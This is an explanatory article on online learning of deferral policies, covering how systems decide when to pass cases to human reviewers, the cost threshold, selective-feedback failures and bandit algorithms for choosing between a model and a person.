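# Updating an AI deferral policy from human feedback: online learning methods, drift and biased corrections

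## What a deferral policy is and how it learns from people

A deferral policy is a rule that decides, case by case, whether an automated system uses its own answer or passes the case to a person. In content moderation, for example, software handles the posts that are easy to classify, and human moderators look at the rest. The system's model produces an answer, such as a label, a diagnosis or a reply to a question. The policy either accepts the case, which means using the model's answer without review, or defers it, which means sending it to a person called the reviewer. Many papers say "expert" instead of "reviewer", but "expert" can also mean a second, stronger model.

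Researchers have mostly trained such policies once, on a stored set of past cases, without updating them afterward. But a policy can also keep learning in use, because each review provides some evidence of how good the model's answers are. How much this helps depends on what evidence the reviews provide and how reliable it is.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose for the moment that the reviewer is always right. Let c_e be the cost of letting a wrong answer through, c_r the cost of one review, and h the model's accuracy on the kind of case at hand, meaning the probability that its answer is right. Accepting then costs c_e(1 − h) on average. Deferring costs c_r, whatever the model would have answered. Deferring is the cheaper choice when

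c_e(1 − h) > c_r, or equivalently h < 1 − c_r/c_e.

The right-hand side of the second form is the deferral threshold, the model accuracy below which a review is worth its cost. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, build on this comparison for a large language model (LLM) whose doubtful answers go to human experts. Their experiments set the cost of a wrong answer, c_e, to 1 and the cost of a review to 0.25, with a further charge for cases waiting in the queue. The running example from here on uses the first two costs and ignores the queue. Since a review costs a quarter as much as a wrong answer, the policy should defer whenever the model's accuracy is below 75%. Accepting an answer costs 0.10 on average at 90% accuracy, which is less than the cost of a review, and 0.40 at 60% accuracy, which is more.

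The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. A firm that loses $400 on a wrong answer and pays $100 for a review has the same 75% threshold, while a hospital where a wrong answer costs a hundred times as much as a review should defer any case in which the AI's confidence is below 99%.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

C. K. Chow derived this rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. The machine could name a character or use the reject option, which sent the character to a second scan or to manual inspection. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow assigns a penalty of 0 to a correct reading, 1 to an error and t to a refusal. The best rule is to refuse whenever the most likely character has a probability below 1 − t. With t = 0.25, this gives the same 75% threshold as before.

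Chow also proved that the errors let through cannot exceed t times the share of cases accepted. In the running example, up to a quarter of the accepted answers could be wrong even when the rule works as intended. The real figure will usually be lower, since most accepted cases lie well above the threshold, but the rule doesn't guarantee this. The derivation also assumes that the probabilities are known. Chow conceded in 1957 that realistic estimates of them are usually hard to get, and learning a deferral policy is largely an attempt to obtain them.

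A constant penalty for refusal also assumes that the outcome after a refusal is equally good for every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) dropped this assumption in *Predict Responsibly* and gave the field its name, learning to defer. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but does badly on the non-pigmented kind. A reject option would send those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues therefore replaced the constant with the reviewer's expected loss on each case, and showed that the reject option is the special case in which that loss is constant. They treated the reviewer as a fixed black box whose errors a policy can learn but not change.

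Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best deferral rule for this setting and a way to train a system to follow it. If reviews cost nothing, the system should defer whenever the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the model. Their training method treats "defer" as an extra label. It rewards the network for giving probability to the true label on every training case, and also to "defer" on cases that the reviewer got right. They proved that this training loss is consistent, meaning that minimising it leads to the best rule given enough data and a flexible enough model.

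Their framework also allows for a charge per review, and with it the threshold for an imperfect reviewer follows in one step. Let q be the reviewer's accuracy. Deferring now costs the review plus the reviewer's own expected errors, c_r + c_e(1 − q), so the policy should defer when

h < q − c_r/c_e.

If the reviewer is right 95% of the time, the threshold in the running example falls from 75% to 70%. A review is worthwhile only when the reviewer's accuracy exceeds the model's by more than 25 percentage points. If the model is right on 60% of a certain type of case and the reviewer on 80%, the model should keep those cases.

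All of this learning happens offline. Mozannar and Sontag assume a stored sample that includes the correct label and the reviewer's decision for every case. The rule does not change after training.

### One turn of the loop

In online learning, the policy learns from live cases as they arrive instead of from a stored sample. Saketos and colleagues group these cases by how consistent the model's answers are. The LLM answers each question 20 times, and the number of answers that agree sets the question's confidence level. The policy keeps an estimate of the model's accuracy at each level.

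Suppose a medical question arrives and 12 of the 20 answers agree. The model was right in seven of the ten completed reviews at that level, so the policy estimates a 70% chance that it is right this time. That is below 75%, so the policy defers. The reviewer reaches the same answer as the model, which brings the record to eight out of eleven, or about 73%, and the policy defers the next question at this level too. If that review also confirms the model's answer, the record becomes nine out of twelve. At exactly 75%, a review no longer saves anything, so the policy accepts the model's answer to the thirteenth question without one.

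This example uses the simplest possible update, which compares a running average with a threshold. Practical systems complicate every step. The person may approve or edit the model's answer instead of working one out from scratch, as in the example. Their response may arrive after the policy has decided a dozen more cases. The algorithm may use a more cautious estimate than an average. The order of events stays the same: a case arrives, the policy decides, a person responds, the estimate changes, and a later decision comes out differently.

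In this example, the policy's estimate of the model's true accuracy h at that level changed, but h itself did not. The model would give the same answers to the same questions before and after the thirteenth case. Retraining the model would change h, possibly for every kind of case at once, and the old reviews would then be evidence about a model that is no longer in use.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), points out that a rejector built separately from the predictor can be added to an existing model of any type. But a fully separate rejector often performs worse, because it cannot learn from the predictor's mistakes. A rejector that uses the model's confidence avoids this problem, though it is only as good as the confidence measure. An organisation that rents an LLM from a vendor and cannot retrain it may have no alternative to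 a separately built rejector.

Mozannar and Sontag give the best argument for training the model and the rejector together. In their example, cases fall into two groups, the model can only separate classes with a straight line, and the reviewer is perfect on the larger group. A model trained alone has to fit both groups and separates neither well. If it is trained with the rejector, the reviewer can handle the larger group and the model can get the smaller one right. Updating only the deferral policy while the model stays fixed forgoes this gain. They expect the gain to be greatest when data or model capacity is limited, so it may be smaller for a large general-purpose model.

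### Regret and exploration

Regret is the usual measure for a policy that learns on the job. It is the policy's extra cumulative loss compared with a stated benchmark policy. Saketos and colleagues use a benchmark that is given the model's true accuracy at every confidence level and faces the same queue. In the running example with a perfect reviewer, each time the learner accepts a case at a level where the model is 60% accurate, it adds 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 to its regret. Deferring a case at a 90% level also adds 0.15, because the review was unnecessary, so a thousand decisions of either kind add as much loss as 150 wrong answers.

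Regret measures how much more loss the policy incurs than the benchmark, so errors that both make don't add to it. When the policy accepts answers at a 90% confidence level, one in ten is wrong, but the benchmark would have accepted the same answers. If regret provably grows more slowly than the number of cases, the average extra loss per case shrinks towards zero, but the system can still make mistakes. Low regret also doesn't show that the benchmark is good. If the confidence levels lump easy and hard questions together, the learner and the benchmark share that weakness, and regret doesn't measure it.

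To reduce regret, a learner sometimes has to explore, which means choosing an action partly for what it will reveal. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, by Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), the algorithm takes the highest-scoring option on most rounds and picks at random among all available options on a small fraction of them. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm instead cautiously assumes that the model is about as inaccurate at each level as the reviews so far allow, which favours deferring until enough evidence has come in. Which approach suits a system depends on what it observes. The learner in Dang and colleagues finds out whether its action was right even when it used the model's answer, whereas in Saketos and colleagues only deferred cases yield labels.

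### Why a fixed policy may not be enough

One reason to keep learning is that the policy may start out wrong. Saketos and colleagues compared their algorithms with a frozen policy that used the share of agreeing answers as the probability of being right. On MedMCQA, which consists of medical multiple-choice questions, that share was nearly useless. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of two Qwen models was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Given the running costs, the smaller model should have sent its most confident answers to review, but the frozen policy treated them as certain. Over 100,000 questions, the frozen policy's regret was 20 to 65 times that of the best learning algorithm. On two sets of mathematics problems, where agreement was a better guide to accuracy, the frozen policy was competitive with the standard version of the learning algorithm.

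The large gap is stronger evidence against trusting a raw confidence score than against fixed policies in general. The questions in these simulations came from an unchanging pool, so a fixed policy fitted to a decent labelled sample would probably have closed most of the gap. The case for updating indefinitely therefore depends on drift, meaning change over time, and four things can drift.

The cases can drift, when new kinds of question appear or a familiar kind becomes harder. Hendrickx and colleagues list drift as one way a model comes to receive inputs unlike its training data. The model can also drift, most obviously when a vendor replaces one version with another. Reviewers can drift as they tire, gain experience or hand over to colleagues. The learned policy can drift too, because its estimates change with each batch of feedback, even when the cases, model and reviewers stay the same.

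A reviewer's accuracy can change even within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Specificity leaves out patients who have cancer, so this drop does not convert directly into a new threshold, but under the cost rule a less accurate reviewer means a lower threshold. If a reviewer's overall accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, the threshold in the running example would fall from 70% to 60%, and a fixed policy would keep sending the reviewer cases that the model should now handle. Mou and colleagues therefore let the reviewer's accuracy vary over time in their formula for the best rule.

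A policy that updates can follow such changes, but only through the feedback it receives, which can be misleading. In the medical example, the policy stopped deferring after two reviews that agreed with the model. If those agreements were luck and only deferred cases yield labels, the policy would receive no further labels to correct it. Reviewers' mistakes can also lean one way. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time at a given level, and a reviewer catches every wrong answer but also overrules one right answer in ten. A policy that treats the reviewer's judgments as correct will record an accuracy of 72% and start deferring cases it should accept. More reviews with the same bias will make the 72% look more certain without correcting it.

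## What each decision reveals, and how learning can stop

A deferral policy's decisions also determine what feedback it gets. If the policy accepts an answer, nobody may check it. If it defers the case, the reviewer supplies an answer, but no customer or patient reacts to the model's answer. Four feedback regimes are common, and they differ in which mistakes can last.

| Feedback regime | What accepting reveals | What deferring reveals | Example | Mistake that can last |
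|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | The right answer and the reviewer's answer | The same | A trial period in which a reviewer also works through every case and the right answers come out later | None for lack of feedback |
| Outcomes that arrive either way | The right answer | The right answer and the reviewer's answer | Forecasts of tomorrow's electricity demand, which meters then record | Underrating the reviewer |
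| Bandit feedback | Whether the model's answer worked | Whether the reviewer's answer worked | Support tickets that customers reopen if the answer did not help | Dropping a good option after early bad luck |
| Review-only feedback | Nothing | The right answer | The medical questions in the running example | Overrating the model |

Bandit feedback is typical of customer service. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (Yuan, 2026) describes systems that answer when they are confident and escalate otherwise. They record only whether a customer reopened the ticket or someone corrected its routing. Review-only feedback is typical where the right answer is expensive to establish. In medicine, for example, nobody finds out whether a quick diagnosis was right unless a specialist examines the patient.

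Outcomes that can be observed whatever the decision are less common than they seem. A lender learns whether an applicant would repay only if somebody grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the standard term for such data, "selective labels". A review may not supply the missing outcome. If the loan officer also refuses the applicant, the lender has a second opinion but still doesn't learn whether the applicant would have repaid.

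### Outcomes, corrections, approvals and silence

A true outcome is a fact about the case, such as a repaid loan or a biopsy result. A correction shows only what a person believes the answer should be, which may be wrong. An approval is usually weaker evidence, because the person saw the model's answer first and may have accepted it without checking carefully.

Silence is even weaker evidence. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) give the example of spam filters in *Apple Tasting*. People often don't check their spam folder, so they don't complain when a good email lands there. Likewise, a support ticket may stay closed because the customer was satisfied or because they gave up.

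A policy that counts silence as approval can overestimate the model's accuracy even with a record for every case. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time and people complain about only half of its wrong answers. Its recorded accuracy is then 80%, which is above the 75% threshold, so the policy accepts answers that it should defer.

A system can also discard feedback it has received. Yuan notes that developers commonly retrain a model on its correct answers and discard the rest. In one run of 5,000 simulated interactions using bank customers' questions, a model retrained this way was at least 95% confident in 91.6% of its answers, and 94.2% of those were right. A model that also learned from its failures was that confident in only 74.3% of its answers, but 98.6% of those were right. If answers below 95% confidence go to a reviewer, learning from failures reduces unreviewed errors from about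 five per hundred questions to one. A 95% threshold makes sense when a review costs a twentieth as much as an error. At that ratio, with a perfect reviewer, the average cost per question falls from 0.057 to 0.023 times the cost of an error.

### The selective-feedback failure

Under review-only feedback, a few lucky results can stop the policy from learning. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time at some confidence level. The threshold is 75%, so the policy should defer every case at that level. It starts with three reviews, then uses the running average of the model's accuracy to decide whether to defer.

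The model gets all three right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The average is then 100%, so the policy accepts the fourth answer. Nobody checks accepted answers, so the average stays at 100% and the policy accepts every later answer too. Each accepted answer adds 0.15 to the policy's regret, or 1,500 over 10,000 cases. The policy's records contain three reviews and no errors. This is the selective-feedback failure, in which the policy wrongly stops deferring some kind of case and so stops receiving the labels that would correct it.

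The 21.6% figure understates the risk, because the policy recalculates its average after every review. If the model got two of the first three cases right, the policy defers the fourth, and another right answer brings the record to exactly 75%, so the policy stops deferring. The chance that it has stopped by the fourth review is 48%, and the chance that it ever stops is 56%. Requiring 20 reviews before using the average lowers the chance that it ever stops to about 17%. A policy that keeps separate records for many kinds of case runs this risk separately for each kind.

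Bandit researchers call a learner greedy if it always takes the option that looks best so far. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives an example in which a greedy learner tries each of two options once and then gets stuck on the worse one with probability 1/4. It gets stuck because it sees only the result of the option it chose. If it saw both results every time, its average for the neglected option would recover, even though decisions would still come one after another. In an exercise in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the learner first tries each option a fixed number of times, and the chance that it never returns to the better option is still at least on the order of the gap between the two.

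### Which mistakes correct themselves

Deferring when the policy should accept adds much less loss, because each review yields a label that helps correct the mistake. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time at another level but gets the first three reviewed cases wrong, so the policy defers. Each needless review adds 0.15 more loss than accepting would have. After 15 more reviews on average, the record reaches 75% correct and the policy begins to accept. The mistake adds a total loss of about 2.25, compared with 1,500 for the wrongful acceptance.

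When the policy is learning how good the reviewer is, the danger is instead that it stops deferring. Suppose it knows that the model is right 65% of the time, and later outcomes show whether the reviewer was right. A reviewer with 95% accuracy puts the threshold at 70%, so the policy should defer. But the reviewer has a 14% chance of making at least one error in the first three cases. One error in three cases lowers the estimate of the reviewer's accuracy to 67% and the threshold to 42%. The policy then keeps every case for the model, so the reviewer can't improve the estimate. By contrast, a reviewer who looks too good at first keeps receiving cases, and their errors soon correct the estimate.

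So the errors that persist are overestimates of the model and underestimates of the reviewer. If outcomes arrive whether or not the policy defers, it can check the model's answer on every case, which removes the danger of overrating the model. The policy can still underrate the reviewer, whose answer exists only for deferred cases. Confidence bounds, a standard remedy, therefore have to be pessimistic about the model and optimistic about the reviewer. They also have to be wide enough, since algorithms that use narrow intervals with a fixed confidence parameter fail too, according to *Bandit Social Learning* (2023).

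Under bandit feedback, whether a policy keeps learning can depend on the information it already has. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) proves that, when the set of possible reward patterns is finite, a greedy learner succeeds if the true value of each inferior option is enough to identify it as inferior. Otherwise, the learner has some chance, possibly very small, of staying with an inferior option forever.

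With a perfect reviewer, for instance, deferring always incurs a loss of 0.25. If a policy accepts answers that are correct 60% of the time, their average loss will be 0.40, which exposes the mistake. If it defers answers that are correct 90% of the time, the only recorded loss is the 0.25 that was already known, so the needless reviews can continue indefinitely.

### From apple tasting to online selective classification

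Theorists have studied one-sided feedback at least since 2000, when Helmbold and colleagues published *Apple tasting*. A learner decides whether to taste or discard each apple in a sequence. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but only tasting shows whether the apple was good. In deferral terms, tasting is a review, a rotten apple is a case that didn't need one, and a discarded good apple is a case the policy should have deferred.

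Helmbold and colleagues converted learners designed for full information into apple tasters. Suppose the original learner tastes at most M₊ rotten apples and discards at most M₋ good ones. Over T apples, the converted learner makes at most M₊ + 2√(T·M₋) mistakes on average. With 10,000 apples and a limit of four mistakes of each kind, the bound rises from 8 mistakes to 404. The converted learner sometimes tastes apples that the original would have discarded. The increase comes partly from the rotten ones among these and partly from good apples it still discards.

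Raman and colleagues worked out when this penalty is unavoidable, assuming that one of the learner's candidate rules is exactly right. The expected number of mistakes then stays constant, grows like √T or grows like T. The √T case does not occur with full information. It arises, for example, when only one of countless varieties is good, because the learner has to keep tasting apples to find it. If instead only one variety is rotten, the learner can taste everything until it meets that variety, so it makes a single mistake. The conversion relied on tasting at random, but *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that learning without randomness is possible whenever learning with it is.

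A deferral policy also has to get the cases it doesn't defer right. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that either name a class or abstain, and that see the correct label only when they abstain. One example is a small device that can send hard cases to an accurate model on a server. The paper compares the learner with the rule that abstains least often among those in a finite set that never make a mistake. It counts the learner's mistakes and excess abstentions separately.

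Their basic algorithm keeps every candidate rule that it has not yet found to be wrong. If all the remaining rules agree on a case, it follows them. If they disagree, it abstains with a small probability p, and otherwise gives one of their answers. The random abstentions work like audits of cases that the learner would otherwise have answered. They eliminate a faulty rule after roughly 1/p mistakes and add about pT abstentions over T cases. Setting p = T^(−m), with m between 0 and 1, gives mistakes of order T^m and excess abstentions of order T^(1−m). For 10,000 cases, m = 1/2 gives mistakes and excess abstentions both of order 100, while m = 1/4 gives mistakes of order 10 and excess abstentions of order 1,000. These figures illustrate the trade-off and are not forecasts, because the full bound on mistakes also grows with the number of candidate rules.

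Gangrade and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better in how the two quantities grow with T. The idea is to compare two worlds that look alike until the learner checks. In one, a certain answer is always right. In the other, it is wrong with a small probability γ, and the learner should abstain. A learner that spends K excess abstentions on average in the safe world must make at least

γ(e^(−2γK)·T − K)

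mistakes on average in the other. The exponential term reflects the chance that K checks turn up no error. With T = 10,000 and γ = 1/K, a learner that spends 100 checks must expect at least 12 mistakes in the bad world, and one that spends only 10 must expect at least 134. However the learner divides its effort, the product of the two quantities is at least of order T.

The benchmark here is stricter than the cost rule, which allows some wrong answers. In experiments by Gangrade and colleagues on images and gas-sensor data, every candidate rule made mistakes, so they dropped only those that erred too often. This version of the algorithm still came close to the best candidates, although the theory doesn't cover it.

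Such trade-offs can also arise without missing labels. Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, considers an adversary who inserts arbitrary cases into an ordinary stream, where abstaining on the inserted cases is not penalized. Earlier work that Montasser cites showed that for some simple problems, either mistakes or abstentions on ordinary cases must grow like √T, even when the learner sees every label.

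### Why ordinary bandit algorithms can fail

Abstaining at random is a crude way to explore, as Gangrade and colleagues acknowledge. Using a standard bandit algorithm instead can be worse. *Online Decision Mediation* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) studies software that mediates between a junior clinician and a senior doctor. For each patient, the software can accept the junior's diagnosis, replace it with its own, or refer the case to the senior doctor, whose answer counts as correct. It gets feedback only from referrals, so a wrong diagnosis in either of the other cases causes harm but goes undetected.

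Bandit algorithms normally assume that every action reveals its own result, but here only asking reveals the correct diagnosis. With three possible diagnoses, the software has five actions: let the junior's answer stand, ask, or give one of the three diagnoses itself. If it explores by choosing among these at random, it learns nothing from four out of five experiments. An optimistic algorithm does worse, because it treats uncertain answers as likely to be right and so asks less often. A greedy policy asks only when its model's uncertainty is high, so slight overconfidence in a wrong diagnosis is enough to stop it asking about similar patients.

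Jarrett and colleagues' method, UMPIRE, gives a question a smaller penalty the more its answer is likely to reduce the model's uncertainty. They tested it on records from an Alzheimer's study, with 2,000 rounds per run and simulated junior clinicians whose diagnoses they altered at random half the time. On average, the greedy policy let 305 wrong diagnoses stand, compared with 260 for a policy that tried a random action in 10% of rounds, 220 for one that used those rounds only to ask, and 90 for UMPIRE. Much of this improvement came from how often UMPIRE asked and when, since a policy that matched its rate of questions over time but ignored which patients were most informative let 128 stand.

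### Learning under an error limit

Some later algorithms do better by assuming more about the cases. Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, represent each question as a point in space and assume that questions with the same answer fill a convex region, one without dents or holes. If a new question falls between questions to which the expert gave the same answer, it must have that answer too. Their most cautious algorithm answers only such questions itself and asks the expert about the rest, so it never makes a mistake and needs no random checks. This holds only if the expert is infallible and the same question always has the same answer.

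The regret of this algorithm grows like (log T)^d, where d is the number of dimensions. For 10,000 questions, that expression exceeds 10,000 in five dimensions, and language models represent text in hundreds of dimensions. Réveillard and colleagues therefore also offer a version that guesses more freely. These results require questions to arrive at random from a fixed source. An adversary who keeps placing questions near the boundary between two answers can force regret to grow in proportion to T.

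Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, limit the error rate directly. A hospital either tests a patient, which reveals whether the patient is ill, or predicts the result from symptoms. With high probability, the share of wrong predictions among all patients so far must stay below a chosen level at every point in time. Their algorithm, SCOUT, estimates a risk score for each patient and tests everyone whose score falls within a band around the dividing line. It widens the band to allow for error in its estimates, so with high probability it tests every patient that a benchmark using the true risks would test.

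SCOUT needs only about √T more tests than that benchmark, up to logarithmic factors. In simulations, its error rate started far below the limit and rose towards it without crossing it. The benchmark always tests some share of patients, so labels keep coming in and the selective-feedback failure does not arise. Since one formula links symptoms to illness for everyone, those labels also improve predictions for untested patients. If the formula is wrong for patients far from the dividing line, however, few tests will reveal it. Baharav and colleagues leave open the case in which the best policy never tests. Their limit also counts tested patients as correct, so if the hospital tests 30% of patients and the limit is 5%, about 7% of the remaining predictions can be wrong.

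Language models that can answer "I don't know" often learn from the reverse of review-only feedback, because a user can rate an answer only if the model shows it. Abstaining hides whether the answer was right, so the mistake that can last here is too much caution. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) addresses this with ExAUL, an algorithm that learns from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings how confident the model must be before it answers. It aims to keep the share of shown answers that are wrong close to a target.

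For each question, ExAUL draws one of 1,000 confidence thresholds at random, favoring those that have done better so far. It can use one rating to score many thresholds. If the model shows an answer with a confidence score of 0.8, every threshold up to 0.8 would have shown the same answer and earned the same rating. Lee and colleagues call this feedback unlocking. It reduces the regret bound to the order achievable with full information, about 32 times (√1,000) lower than the bound for a standard bandit algorithm.

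In simulated conversations with a target error rate of 10%, the error rate among shown answers fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with 19% for a model that always answered. A smaller language model supplied the ratings, so the experiments didn't test how real users respond or how often they stay silent.

Lee and colleagues also mixed two sets of questions, one harder than the other. When only 20% of the questions came from the harder set, GPT-5.4's overall error rate was 7.0%, well within the target. On the harder questions alone, the rate stayed between about 16% and 21% whatever the mix. The guarantee covers the stream as a whole, so a policy can meet its target and still have a high error rate on one kind of question.

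## Bandit algorithms for choosing between a model and a person

When the result of each choice can be observed, a deferral policy can treat the model and the reviewer as two options of unknown value and learn by trying them. This is a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines, called "arms", each with its own average payout, and learns about a machine only by playing it.

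In a contextual bandit, the learner is given a context before it chooses an arm. The context is a list of numbers x that describes the case, such as the model's confidence, the length of the question and the reviewer's success rate so far. After choosing, the learner receives a reward, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Over many cases it learns which arm suits which context.

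The policy in the running example keeps a separate record for each confidence level, so a review at one level is no evidence about another. A contextual bandit usually assumes a formula that links the levels. In the linear version, each arm a has an unknown list of weights θ_a, and its expected reward is x·θ_a, the sum of the features x after each is multiplied by its weight. Every observation of an arm then improves the predictions for that arm in all contexts. But if the formula is wrong, the predictions can be wrong for whole groups of cases, no matter how much data comes in.

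### Upper confidence bounds

A learner that uses upper confidence bounds (UCB) picks the arm with the highest estimate plus margin of error, whereas a greedy learner compares only the estimates. Suppose reviews are free, and on similar cases the model was right in 80% of 400 trials and the reviewer in 78% of 100. Let the margin of error after n trials be 1/√n, which is 5 percentage points for the model and 10 for the reviewer. The upper bounds are then 85% for the model and 88% for the reviewer, so the UCB learner defers to the reviewer.

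If the reviewer keeps scoring 78%, the upper bound on the reviewer's accuracy drops below 85% after about 105 more reviews, and the learner switches to the model. If the reviewer's true accuracy is 90%, the extra reviews will show it, whereas a greedy learner would have stayed with the model.

Optimism works in bandit algorithms because choosing an overrated arm produces data that reduce its upper bound. Choosing the model doesn't produce such data when feedback comes only from review, so Saketos and colleagues use a lower bound on the model's accuracy, together with a review queue.

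### One reviewer and a fixed budget

*Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2024) uses upper confidence bounds to choose between a fixed model and one reviewer when the budget for reviews is limited. The inputs are the number of cases T, the total budget B and a context for each case. A review costs between 0 and 1, and the algorithm may have to learn this cost too.

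The algorithm estimates separate weights for the model's reward, the reviewer's reward and the cost of a review. It assumes a generalized linear model, in which the expected reward is μ(x·θ_a). The function μ can leave the sum as it is or pass it through an S-shaped curve that keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. After each case, the algorithm refits the weights to everything it has observed. The optimistic version of x·θ_a is

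x·θ̂_a + β√(xᵀM_a⁻¹x),

where θ̂_a is the current estimate, M_a summarises the contexts in which the algorithm has seen arm a's reward, and β sets the level of confidence. The square root is large for a case unlike any that the arm has handled. If the context only records which group a case belongs to, it reduces to 1/√n for a group with n observations, as in the example above.

After an initial period of random choices, the algorithm defers when

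U_r − U_m > λL_c.

Here U_r and U_m are upper bounds on the reviewer's and the model's rewards, L_c is a lower bound on the cost of the review, and λ is a price that changes as the budget runs down. This is the earlier rule h < q − c_r/c_e, with optimistic estimates and a changing price.

The price is λ = γT/B, where γ lies between 0 and 1. The price rises after a case that uses more than the average allowance of B/T and falls after one that uses less. Suppose every review costs 1 and the budget covers a quarter of the cases. A review uses 0.75 more than the allowance and an accepted case uses 0.25 less, so one review and three acceptances leave the price roughly unchanged. At γ = 0.05 the price is 0.2, and the algorithm defers only if the reviewer looks more than 20 percentage points better than the model. When the budget is almost gone, the algorithm stops deferring.

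The benchmark is the best fixed policy that keeps to the budget on average. With high probability, the regret is at most of order

(OPT/B + 1)·d·√T,

up to logarithmic factors and constants, where OPT is the benchmark's total reward and d is the number of features. The proof assumes that the formulas are right, that cases come from a fixed source and that random noise is unrelated to the context. It also needs a budget larger than about √d·T^(3/4). For the 20 features and 50,000 cases in one of the simulations, that expression is about 15,000, while the simulated budget was 8,000. The condition ignores constant factors, so the comparison is rough, and the average regret per case still shrank over time. But an organisation that can afford to review only a few percent of its cases should not count on the guarantee.

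### Tests with recorded human decisions

Reid and colleagues also replayed decisions that people had already made. In one dataset, 396 participants each solved ten knapsack problems, choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The model was a simple rule that repeatedly takes the item with the best ratio of value to weight and stops after four items. On average it did about as well as the participants, but it did well on different problems. The budget for deferring was measured in participants' time. With no limit on that budget, the bandit did clearly better than either the participants or the rule alone.

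Regret in this test grew like T^(2/3), faster than the √T in the theory. Reid and colleagues suspect that harder problems produce noisier results, which breaks the assumption about noise. Regret was also much higher with a tight budget, because the algorithm had fewer reviews to learn from.

In a second dataset, 145 people classified distorted photographs. The algorithm did worst when the budget was smallest and the image model was weak. Many people took much longer than the median, and the algorithm predicted these times poorly, so it misidentified which reviews would be quick. Estimates of review time can therefore matter as much as estimates of accuracy when reviewers are scarce.

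Most of these experiments used what Reid and colleagues call full information, where the algorithm receives the model's result on every case but the reviewer's result only after deferring. This corresponds to outcomes that arrive whether or not the algorithm defers, and is less strict than the full-information regime in the earlier table. Switching to bandit feedback made little difference overall. The extra information helped slightly in simulations, but the linear version did slightly better without it on the knapsack problems. One possible reason is that constant observation narrows the margin of error for the model's estimated performance while the reviewer's stays wide, so an optimistic rule defers too often.

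Another simulation tested when learning about the reviewer helps. It compared the bandit with a rule that already knew the model's expected reward and deferred whenever that reward fell below the best possible cutoff. The bandit had no significant advantage over this rule when the reviewer was strong exactly where the model was weak. It did better when the reviewer's strengths were unrelated to the model's, because the model's confidence then does not help predict where the reviewer will do well.

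### Several reviewers who come and go

Dang and colleagues' algorithm learns to classify and to defer at the same time, and the pool of available reviewers can differ from case to case. It can assign one of n labels or defer to one of n_e reviewers, which gives N = n + n_e actions. Each action has a linear score, and the algorithm learns by adjusting the weights used to compute these scores.

The algorithm minimises a surrogate loss, which stands in for the number of mistakes and changes gradually with the scores. It can't minimise the number of mistakes directly, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the chosen action the same, so counting mistakes doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. The surrogate is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so small steps downhill lead towards the minimum.

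If action a is the right one, the surrogate's penalty is the sum of max(0, 1 + s_b) over every other action b, where s_b is the score of action b. The penalty is zero only when all the other scores are −1 or lower. The full surrogate applies this penalty once for the true label and once for each available reviewer, and multiplies each reviewer's penalty by 1 minus that reviewer's cost on the case. The cost includes the reviewer's fee and any error, so a reviewer who was right and charged a low fee pulls the policy towards deferring to them.

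Each case then involves four steps:

1. The algorithm subtracts the average weights of the available actions from each of them. The scores now add up to zero, and their ranking stays the same.
2. It takes the highest-scoring action with probability 1 − g. Otherwise it picks uniformly at random among all available actions, including the favourite.
3. It learns whether the chosen action was right and uses this to estimate the surrogate loss.
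4. It moves the weights a small step downhill. If they have grown beyond a preset size, it scales them back, which is why the method is called projected gradient descent.

### Why rare observations count for more

The third step needs a correction because the algorithm collects far more observations of favoured actions than of others. The standard correction is importance weighting, which divides each observation by the probability of having made it.

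With two actions and g = 0.1, half of the random choices fall on the less-favoured action, so it is chosen 5% of the time and its observed loss is multiplied by 1/0.05 = 20. The favoured action is chosen 95% of the time, and its loss is multiplied by about 1.05. If the less-favoured action's true loss is always 1, its estimated loss is 20 in one case in twenty and 0 in the others. The average is correct, since 0.05 × 20 = 1, but the variance is 0.05 × 20² − 1² = 19, compared with about 0.05 for the favoured action under the same assumption. A single rare observation can also move the weights 20 times as far as it would without the correction.

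With two labels and no reviewer, there are only two actions, and Dang and colleagues' algorithm needs no weighting because it can work out the true label from one right-or-wrong signal. Adding one reviewer makes three actions, and at g = 0.1 the feedback on each less-favoured action is weighted 30-fold.

Exploring less makes the weights larger. At g = 0.01, the rare action in the two-action example would count 200 times. Over T cases, random choices contribute at most gT to the regret, and the variance from the weights contributes an amount of order √(T/g). The two are equal at g = T^(−1/3), where both are of order T^(2/3). Dang and colleagues therefore set g to t^(−1/3) on case t, with a cap of one half. That gives g = 0.1 on the thousandth case and about 700 random choices in the first 10,000.

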